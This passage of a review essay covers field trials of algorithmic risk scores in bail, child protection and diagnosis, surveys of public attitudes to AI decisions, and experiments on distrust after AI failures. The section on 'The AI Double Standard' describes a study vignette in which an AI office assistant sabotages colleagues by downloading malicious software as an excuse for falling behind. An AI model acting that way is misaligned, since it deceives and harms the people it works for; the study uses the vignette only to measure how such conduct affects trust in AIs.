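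| Share of all cases in the group | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

With the score, the judge's rate of visible mistakes was 1.1 points lower and the rate of invisible mistakes was 0.7 points lower. A total improvement of less than 2 points could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also found no significant improvement.

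They then asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judge, working without the tool, required it for 25%. Always following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each person, was also harsher than the judge.

In Wisconsin, overruling the tool usually led to more lenient decisions, which protected non-white people from its harshness. In Kentucky, the tool's recommendations were more lenient than the judges, so overruling them led to harsher decisions, and this harshness fell more heavily on Black defendants. The effect of human discretion on bias depends on whether the tool is harsher or more lenient than the people using it.

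### Why the trial changed so little

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarize the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* and report that the tool influenced decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But new crimes, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

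Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. The other is that bail seemed to make little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If so, even a perfect forecast of who will misbehave would be of limited use, because for most people the decision would not prevent it. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, and develops an alternative "counterfactual" instrument that takes account of how people would act under different decisions.

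Some places have reported better results. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the tool, without an increase in missed hearings or new charges. The county changed other policies at the same time and had already been using a different risk tool, so the new tool may not be the reason for the improvement.

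### Child protection in Pennsylvania and Colorado

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. A machine-learning model scores each report by using the family's records to estimate the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

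*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions. The algorithmic tool alone would have produced an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children, but the difference was 9 points when staff made the decisions. In interviews, staff said they considered the whole situation and allowed for what the tool missed.

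This is good evidence that the staff's decisions were less unequal than the tool's. It does not show that using the tool reduced inequality in the staff's decisions, because the comparison is with the tool acting alone rather than with staff who had no score.

In a randomised trial in Colorado, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) gave child protection workers a risk score for some reports and not for others. Hospital treatment for injuries fell by around 30% among children in the group with scores, and racial disparities narrowed. Notes of the workers' discussions suggest that the score let them concentrate on other details of the report, and they did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores.

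The Colorado workers discussed cases as a team and had information that the model lacked. Those conditions may matter as much as the software, and one trial cannot separate their effects from the software's.

### Doctors and deliberately wrong advice

The clearest medical evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which clinicians judge written cases. These fall between laboratory and field studies because the participants are professionals but no patient depends on their answers.

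In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute breathing failure. The clinicians saw notes, test results and a chest X-ray. Some also received advice from a model deliberately biased towards diagnosing, for example, pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, or heart failure in anyone with obesity.

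| Advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with an explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with an explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Highlighting in an irrelevant area should have alerted the clinicians that the model was biased, but the explanations did not clearly reduce the harm.

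Language models produce a similar pattern. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given correct advice. All 44 had completed training in how to use AI and check its output.

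*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher on treatment decisions than doctors with conventional resources. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but doctors may then check the advice less often and miss mistakes that remain.

Allegheny's staff seem to have noticed bad scores more often than these doctors noticed bad advice, possibly because the staff could read family records that sometimes contradicted the faulty scores, whereas a wrong but fluent diagnosis fits the case well enough to seem reasonable. This explanation is a guess, since the settings differ in many other ways.

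### The case that algorithms reduce bias

Judges are not neutral even without an algorithm. In New York City, they release White defendants more often than Black defendants. Because cases reach judges almost at random, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull could estimate how much of this gap reflects a real difference in the risk of misconduct. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to judges treating Black and White defendants with the same risk differently.

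Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated replacing New York's judges with an algorithm. They could not know how jailed defendants would have behaved, so they started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released. The algorithm then chose which of them to jail, until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's. Because the judges had similar cases, the researchers could compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judge's.

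The algorithm could cut the jail population by up to an estimated 42% with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to an estimated 24% with no more people in jail. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These estimates are the strongest quantitative argument that algorithms can reduce bias, because the gains do not require a trade-off between fairness and safety.

The simulation replaces judges with the tool, but in practice judges keep the final say and often ignore it. "Crime" in the main results meant failing to return to court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The simulation also treats a judge's decision to release a risky 19-year-old as a bad forecast.

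Stevenson and Doleac object to this last assumption. Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants at every level of risk, which looks more like a deliberate policy than a forecasting error. If judges elsewhere do the same, part of the simulated gain comes from overriding their values, and a tool that only advises them will not achieve that part. In Kentucky, releases rose by 4 points out of a potential 37, which fits this objection.

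*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied an AI voice agent that interviewed job applicants itself, while human recruiters made every hiring decision. The study randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the AI, or a choice between the two. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews resulted in 12% more job offers and 17% more applicants still in the job after a month. The share of applicants who reported gender discrimination fell from about 6% to 3%.

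That result is encouraging, and it comes from real jobs rather than a simulation. But applicants' reports don't measure whether equally good men and women got the same offers. The AI also conducted the interviews without scoring the candidates, so the result is better evidence for asking everyone similar questions than for automated selection.

### How repeated use complicates measurement

As people use a decision-support tool, they may come to trust it too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 dealt with these changes.

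The invented figures below show how it can mislead. They give the share of cases that a doctor diagnoses correctly.

| Doctor's experience with the tool | Today's case with the tool | Today's case without it |
|---|---|---|
| None before today | 84% | 80% |
| A year of daily use | 78% | 74% |

The tool at first raises the accuracy of a doctor who is new to it by 4 points, from 80% to 84%, which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. After a year of use, accuracy with the tool falls 6 points to 78%, the habituation effect. The overall effect of adopting the tool is therefore a loss of 2 points. The doctor has also lost some skill, and now gets only 74% right when the tool is unavailable.

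Suppose a trial switches the tool on for a random half of each experienced doctor's cases. It would show a 4-point benefit, with 78% when the tool is on and 74% when it is off, because the doctor's unaided decisions have also deteriorated. Vicente and Matute showed that such carry-over can happen in the laboratory, where participants kept making a biased AI's errors after they lost access to it.

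Dane County's trial used this design, with the same judge deciding cases with and without the score. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the county's data to simulate judges who respond to the tool in different ways, and examines how much these responses could distort the estimated effect.

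Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the decision-makers instead. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at staggered dates. Comparing newcomers, experienced users and people who have just lost access would separate the effects. However, such a trial needs many decision-makers, and a small county court may have only a few.

### What this means for human oversight

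The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but an amendment has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Giving reviewers the right to overrule software does not by itself make oversight a reliable safeguard. Reviewers in both Allegheny County and Kentucky were free to disagree with the tool, but they reduced disparities in Allegheny County and increased them in Kentucky. Reviewers are most likely to help when they have relevant information that the software lacks, and the time and authority to act on it. Even then they can miss errors, as the doctors did, and general warnings to users are only a partial remedy.

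Agencies should therefore check the overrulings as well as the software. They would need to record each recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any difference, then compare overruling rates between groups of people with the same score. They would also need to compare the rates across offices and reviewers, because in the two-county example, an inspector who looked only for unequal treatment by each judge would find nothing wrong.

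They also need an up-to-date human baseline. Amsterdam lost its baseline when its model replaced staff screening entirely. An agency could keep one by having some staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's score, ideally including staff who have never used the tool.

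## Opinion surveys on AI in consequential decisions

The people scored by a decision system usually can't overrule it, unlike the judges, caseworkers and doctors who use it. Opinion surveys measure whether the public would accept such a system. The answers depend heavily on whether the question is about a particular decision, such as parole, or just about "AI".

### Who should make the final decision?

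In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 American adults about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. Between 45% and 54% thought AI should play no part. The year before, 7% to 9% of people in New Jersey said they would let AI make final decisions of this kind (ROI-NJ, *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J*, 2025).

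Many of the systems in the audits and field studies only advised a person. More people accept this arrangement than accept AI deciding alone, but they are still a minority. In the 2026 survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions in the same way. Adding those who would let AI decide alone, fewer than 44% accepted any use of it in hiring. An employer's promise that a human always makes the final decision will therefore fail to reassure about half the public.

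People are much more open to AI that reads medical scans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March 2026. Even when asked to imagine an AI tool proven to be more accurate than a human, only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a sign of distrust. But a second reader is useful whenever the two make different mistakes, so some of the 81% may have wanted the best result. Fear of inaccurate AI is probably not the only reason people want a human involved, because respondents were told to assume the AI was more accurate than the human.

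YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens in the spring how AI compares with people who do various jobs for a living. Each person rated 15 of 22 abilities, so each row below is based on about 750 people's ratings.

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% | 14% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% | 18% |
| Choosing job candidates | 12% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
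| Judging court cases | 10% | 10% | 57% | 23% |

Opinions of AI in hiring seem slow to improve. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that fewer people than in 2023 thought AI was worse than humans at driving, financial advice and medical advice. The share who thought it was worse at hiring recommendations had hardly changed.

### Worry about bias

In the YouGov survey, 32% of people trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56% trusted it not much or not at all. Many seem unsure what they expect to go wrong, however. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) covers 4,073 American adults in September and October 2025. Three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could treat groups unfairly, but when asked what effect it would have on bias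 and discrimination, they gave these answers:

| Expected effect of AI on bias and discrimination | Share |
|---|---|
| Increase | 26% |
| Reduce | 18% |
| No effect | 16% |
| Unsure | 39% |

At least 49% of people (75 − 26) were therefore concerned about unfair treatment but did not say that AI would increase it. These answers are compatible, because someone may expect a bank's software to reproduce the bias of its loan officers, which would be unfair but no worse than before. Being unsure is also reasonable, because AI advice widened racial gaps in some of the field studies and narrowed them in others.

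Few surveys cover both AI bias and human bias, which makes it hard to tell distrust of AI from distrust of whoever makes the decision. A person can think that AI is biased and still prefer it to a prejudiced manager. One survey that covers both is the polling company Ipsos' 2025 survey of 30 countries, in which 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate and 45% trusted other people not to (*Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 2025).

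In a similar comparison, Consumer Reports found that respondents were about as likely to want an explanation for a rejected loan application whether AI or people had made the decision. If AI had made it, 63% would want a list of all the factors and their importance, compared with 61% if people had.

### Bias, errors and jobs

Bias looks like a much less pressing concern when people have to choose between worries. Consumer Reports asked people to name up to three of the biggest risks of AI in financial services.

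| Risk | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Errors introduced by AI | 45% |
| Job losses | 41% |
| Weakened data security | 36% |
| Worse customer service | 32% |
| Decisions that are difficult to understand or challenge | 28% |
| Predatory targeting for risky products | 25% |
| Increased bias in decision-making | 16% |

Intrusive marketing, which the table leaves out, also came ahead of increased bias, at 23%. On a matching list of benefits, 23% picked *reduced* bias. The ranking may understate concern about fairness, because predatory targeting and decisions that people can't challenge are also unfair. But failure clearly worried people more than bias did. Job losses came second, even though the survey was about banks and insurers.

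Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

People also rarely mention bias unprompted. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the main reasons Americans gave, in their own words, for calling AI unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation.

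### The general mood

Most polls ask about AI in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Pew surveyed another 3,488 in June for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results of a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

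| Source | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
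| Gallup | Annual survey | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal amounts |
| Labow | 24–28 September | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, about 25% right |

None of these questions mentions decisions about people. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten Americans named chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. People who say they are concerned about AI may therefore be thinking of homework, fake videos or science fiction rather than parole scores. Many people also expect job losses, so the 52% in Pew's June survey should not be read as a measure of opinion on biased decisions.

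The AP-NORC poll is more relevant. About eight in ten people thought the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on both. But "human control" could mean a caseworker reviewing a benefit claim or a safeguard against superintelligent machines.

### How countries differ

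In 2025, the OECD asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when using AI. On average, 43% expected services better tailored to their needs and 42% expected lower costs. Only 35% expected fair and unbiased treatment, and 37% expected humans to keep the final say in critical areas.

Since 35% expected fairness and another 35% expected none of the six outcomes, the remaining 30% or so expected some benefit from government AI but not fair treatment. Many people therefore object for reasons other than doubting that the software will work. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, understandably, since the question was about what agencies might do in future.

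In countries including Estonia, Norway, Ireland and the United Kingdom, more than 40% of people had little confidence in government use of AI, while people in Korea and Switzerland were more positive. Within countries, people who trusted the government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with higher trust in government were not necessarily more optimistic.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares more countries, using the 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults. Trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Despite their national scandals, trust in the Netherlands (48%) was almost the same as in Belgium and Germany (49% each), and trust in Australia (46%) was higher than in Canada (40%) or Great Britain (39%). This is only weak evidence against scandals having a large and lasting effect, because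 the countries differ in many other ways and trust might have been higher without the scandals.

People in emerging economies generally trust AI more than people in advanced ones. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that the difference remains after adjusting for age and education. The samples may still explain part of the difference. The AI Index notes that the Nigerian participants in this online survey were more urban and better educated than the population, and adjusting for education does not correct for where people live.

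### People more exposed to discrimination

The surveys only partly support the idea that the people most likely to suffer from biased decisions are the most distrustful of AI. This pattern would be expected if biased decisions were the main cause of distrust.

In the OECD survey, 40% of people who felt they might face discrimination expected none of the six good outcomes, compared with 35% of all respondents. The gap by education was larger, with 42% of people with less formal education expecting none, compared with 28% of the highly educated. Women were more likely than men to expect none (38% compared with 31%).

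In the Consumer Reports survey, 32% of Black respondents chose less bias in financial decisions as one of their top priorities for better financial services, compared with 20% to 22% of White, Hispanic and Asian respondents. The question did not mention AI, so the result shows concern about biased financial decisions whether people or machines make them.

Gottfried and colleagues found that Black Americans were less negative than White Americans about AI in general, with 35% of Black adults expecting it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 43% of White adults. Perhaps some people who have experienced discrimination by humans hope that software will be fairer, but the survey didn't include a question about this. Respondents may also have been thinking of chatbots.

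Surveys differ on whether older or younger people are more pessimistic about AI. In the OECD's survey, 41% of people aged 50 and over expected no benefits from government use of AI, compared with 24% of those under 30. In Pew's February survey, the youngest adults were the most likely to be pessimistic about AI's effect on society (48%), and people over 65 were the least likely (35%). Young people may expect more from digital public services but still fear for their careers.

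Party loyalty also affects confidence in AI, and its effect can change quickly. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers-led researchers that they were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence hardly moved. AI failures probably would not have pushed the two parties in opposite directions, so politics is a more likely explanation.

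### Why use and worry rise together

People do not seem to relax about AI as they get used to it. In the Rutgers-led survey, 48% of daily AI users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, and the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

One reason is that people who use AI as a tool can discard what it produces, such as a draft letter, but applicants can't disregard a rejection when AI is used to judge them. Many people also have little choice about using AI, since nearly a third of employed adults in the Rutgers-led survey said their job required it.

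People who use AI tend to be more positive about it overall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults, conducted in June and July 2026, that separated people who had not used AI in the past month from those who had used it many times or almost every day.

| Expects a negative effect over ten years on ... | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
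| The United States overall | 54% | 29% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% |

Heavy users were far less pessimistic about AI overall, but just as worried about jobs and privacy. Their good experiences with a chatbot give them little evidence of what employers and companies will do with AI.

Worry can also increase across a country while users remain calmer than non-users. The figures below are invented.

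| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults who use AI | 30% | 60% |
| Users who are worried | 30% | 45% |
| Non-users who are worried | 50% | 65% |
| All adults who are worried | 44% | 53% |

If the only change had been that more people used AI, and new users had become as calm as existing ones, overall worry would have fallen to 38%. It rises here because both users and non-users became more worried. So even if a survey finds that users are calmer than non-users in a given year, it doesn't show that wider use will make the public calmer.

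Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness about AI across 32 countries, often in the same people.

### How the sample affects the results

Pew, AP-NORC and Annenberg use probability samples, inviting people chosen at random. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers. The Rutgers-led survey used a non-random online sample with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. Its researchers then weighted the answers to match the population on these and other characteristics, including education and internet use.

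Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Suppose half of all adults are technology enthusiasts, and that 12% of enthusiasts but only 4% of other people would let AI decide on parole. The true figure is 8%. If enthusiasts make up 80% of an online sample, and 80% of every age and education group within it, the survey's estimate will be 10.4% even after weighting by age and education.

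An error of that size would not change the main finding that very few people want AI to make such decisions alone. If online volunteers are keener on technology than average, the true share is probably even lower. Small differences, such as 48% versus 50% in the worry figures, are much less reliable.

Estimates of AI use offer a rough check on the surveys. In the Rutgers-led survey, 27% of adults said they used AI daily, as did about a quarter in Pew's February survey. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) put daily use at 21% in November 2025, up from 14% that April. In the Annenberg survey, only 16% reported using AI "almost every day" in the past month. The Rutgers figure is on the high side, but results from the three random samples (Pew, NORC and Annenberg) also differ from each other.

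### How the wording affects the results

The Gallup and Quinnipiac results in the earlier table look very different, although both polls asked about harm and good. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% did. Quinnipiac's published results have no such category, so people with mixed views had to lean one way or decline to answer, which raised the figures for both harm and good. The questions also covered different subjects, since Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives.

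The same effect explains why 80% of Americans were "concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll but only 52% were "more concerned than excited" in Pew's. Another 37% in Pew's survey were equally concerned and excited, so up to 89% had at least some concern.

Consumer Reports' figures on loans show how much wording matters, even among the same respondents. Only 20% would be comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgage applications, yet 35% would at least somewhat trust financial companies to use AI responsibly in "making decisions about loan or credit approvals". Trust was only slightly higher, at 39%, when the question was about AI *helping* to decide. Of those who believed they had already had an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% felt negative. Some of the positive answers may have come from people who got the loan.

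Surveys of trust are also a poor guide to how much people rely on AI. Participants in the laboratory experiments often followed AI advice even though they knew it could be wrong.

### Why these surveys cannot show what caused the concern

A survey taken once cannot show that AI failures caused people's concern. Suppose one found that 70% of people who had heard of Robodebt distrusted government AI, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. Hearing about the scandal might have made people distrustful, but people who already distrusted the government might also have been more likely to hear about it.

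The OECD's analysis also does not establish cause. In its survey, optimism about government AI was linked more strongly to confidence that the government will regulate new technologies properly than to any other view about government. Better regulation might make people more optimistic, or both answers might reflect a general faith in government.

Few people can knowingly base their opinions on their own experience of automated decisions. Only 16% of Americans in the Consumer Reports survey thought they had ever been subject to an automated credit decision. The rest must rely on news, conversations, politics or their experience of other software, and the surveys do not separate these influences.

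Repeated surveys can at least show when opinion changed. Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became widely known. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, Michigan's false fraud findings and Amazon's hiring tool had all been in the news years earlier. Ipsos also found that attitudes around the world changed suddenly between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since.

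This timing suggests that scandals about decision systems were not the main cause of Americans' *general* concern about AI. They may still have shaped opinions about specific uses, such as parole or hiring, but no comparable survey series on those uses goes back that far. ChatGPT might also have made people take older stories about AI failures more seriously.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be more informative. Annenberg questioned 1,241 people in both early spring and summer 2026. Their opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 percentage points, but their expectations of AI's effect on the country did not clearly change. If researchers also asked what people had heard about a particular failure, they could check whether those who learned of it between interviews became more distrustful than the others. The people who noticed the story might still differ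 from those who missed it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads about a failure.

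## Experiments on whether failures cause distrust

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) describe 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. They tested whether people who learn that one algorithm made a mistake about benefits expect a different algorithm to make the same mistake, and whether people generalize from one mistake more readily with algorithms than with human officials.

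### Two versions of the same news story

In the first study, 205 Americans read a story adapted from real news about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that "an algorithm" had recalculated her hours, and half read that "a person" had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The next two studies used stories from Britain and Michigan.

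| Story | Participants | Rating for another algorithm | Rating for another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care in Arkansas | 205 online volunteers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Benefit payments in Britain | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud accusations in Michigan | 202 people with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |

The gap was about half a point each time, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The effect was consistent but modest, and readers of both versions tended to expect more errors.

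The two versions are not quite equivalent, because a reader can take "a person" to mean one careless employee, whereas an algorithm normally handles every claim. A later study partly addressed this by adding a third version that attributed the failure to a brand. Readers expected errors from another brand about as much as from another person (4.21 and 4.46), and clearly less than from another algorithm (5.14).

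### Why algorithms seem alike

People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Longoni and colleagues argue that people treat algorithms as one of these other groups, so one faulty algorithm seems representative of the rest.

They first tested this by asking 502 people how similar the algorithms (or people) doing such work were to one another. Participants rated algorithms 5.60 out of 7 for similarity and people 4.46. In a statistical analysis, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no clear difference. But participants rated similarity after predicting errors, so some may have called algorithms alike to justify their predictions.

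A stronger test varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of the 403 participants also read that the algorithms (or people) in different states had little in common. The algorithm version explained that states used different contractors.

| | Rating for another algorithm | Rating for another person |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Message stressing differences | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The message removed most of the gap, and the remaining 0.19 points could be due to chance. If people simply disliked algorithms, learning that algorithms differ should not have narrowed the gap this much. But the message was blunt, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

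Human oversight had an even larger effect. Another 304 people read about a failure in Michigan and then rated Ohio's plans. They gave 5.39 to an algorithm deciding alone, 4.60 to a person, and 4.30 to an algorithm assisting a person who made the final decision. The last two ratings did not clearly differ.

The field evidence doesn't justify that much reassurance, since human reviewers catch some errors and miss others. The failed algorithm in the story also had no human reviewers, so the study doesn't show how people would react to the failure of a system that already had them, as the Dutch childcare model did.

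In a study of 400 people, the gap was clear only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.41.

### The missing baseline

Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the results do not show what people expected beforehand. The invented figures below show two ways to arrive at the same final ratings.

| Possibility | Rated | Before the story | After the story | Rise |
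|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms' failures spread further | Algorithm | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| | Person | 4.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| People already expected more errors from algorithms | Algorithm | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| | Person | 4.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

Only the first possibility is algorithmic transference. In some studies, Longoni and colleagues told all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, but participants could still have believed that algorithms made errors more often than this average. The effect of the message about differences favours the first possibility. Including a group that read no failure story would have tested this more directly.

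### Claiming benefits and trusting agencies

Three of the studies also asked people how likely they would be to apply for help if they needed it and their state used an algorithm (or a person) to handle claims. Higher numbers mean people were *less* willing to apply.

| Service | Participants | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 299 people matched to the US population | 3.15 | 2.63 |
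| Cash assistance for families | 201 parents or expectant parents | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection | 200 online volunteers | 4.36 | 3.56 |

Participants were less willing to apply after an algorithm's failure, although for disability benefits the average answer was still on the "likely" side of the scale. The question was hypothetical, and someone who can't pay the rent may apply even if they distrust the algorithm.

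Expected errors accounted for only 24% to 30% of these differences. Most of the reluctance therefore had another source, perhaps a dislike of having an algorithm handle the claim at all.

The effect on trust was larger. In one study, 200 people read about a failed attempt by police in Allegheny County to use either an algorithm or a person to prevent child abuse. They then rated their trust in Rhode Island's police if that department did the same. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person, and expected errors again explained only about a quarter of the gap. The study measured trust in one agency using one kind of tool, so it does not show that trust in government as a whole would fall.

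A feeling of losing control may explain some of the remaining distrust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a survey experiment on AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Descriptions of efficiency gains raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control. Descriptions emphasising that AI decisions could be hard to understand, challenge or reverse lowered both. People can therefore be uneasy about a system that works well, and fixing its errors would not remove that unease.

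### One AI's misconduct and the reputation of all AIs

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, included the kind of baseline that Longoni and colleagues lacked. Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and the software disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

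Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant's whole group was to act immorally. The first experiment had about 720 participants and the second had 684.

| Assistant in the story | Group rated | After normal conduct | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human | Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AI called Ezal | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
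| Human called Ezal | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 (could be chance) |

In the first experiment, one assistant's sabotage damaged the reputation of both chatbots and human assistants, and the difference in damage between the two groups could be due to chance. In the second, it damaged only the reputation of AIs. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

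The phrase could mislead, because participants thought worse of humans than of AIs throughout the second experiment. Even after an AI's sabotage, they rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally (3.61 against 4.15). Most adults have also met thousands of people and know much less about AIs, so one saboteur should barely change their opinion of humanity but could reasonably change their opinion of AIs more.

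Unlike the first experiment, the second also gave the assistant a name, used much broader groups, and had participants rate both humans and AIs. Manoli and colleagues can't tell which change stopped the effect from spreading among humans. Their results are good evidence that one AI's misconduct can harm the reputation of other AIs, and weaker evidence that this happens more with AIs than with people.

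### How one decision affects judgements of the next

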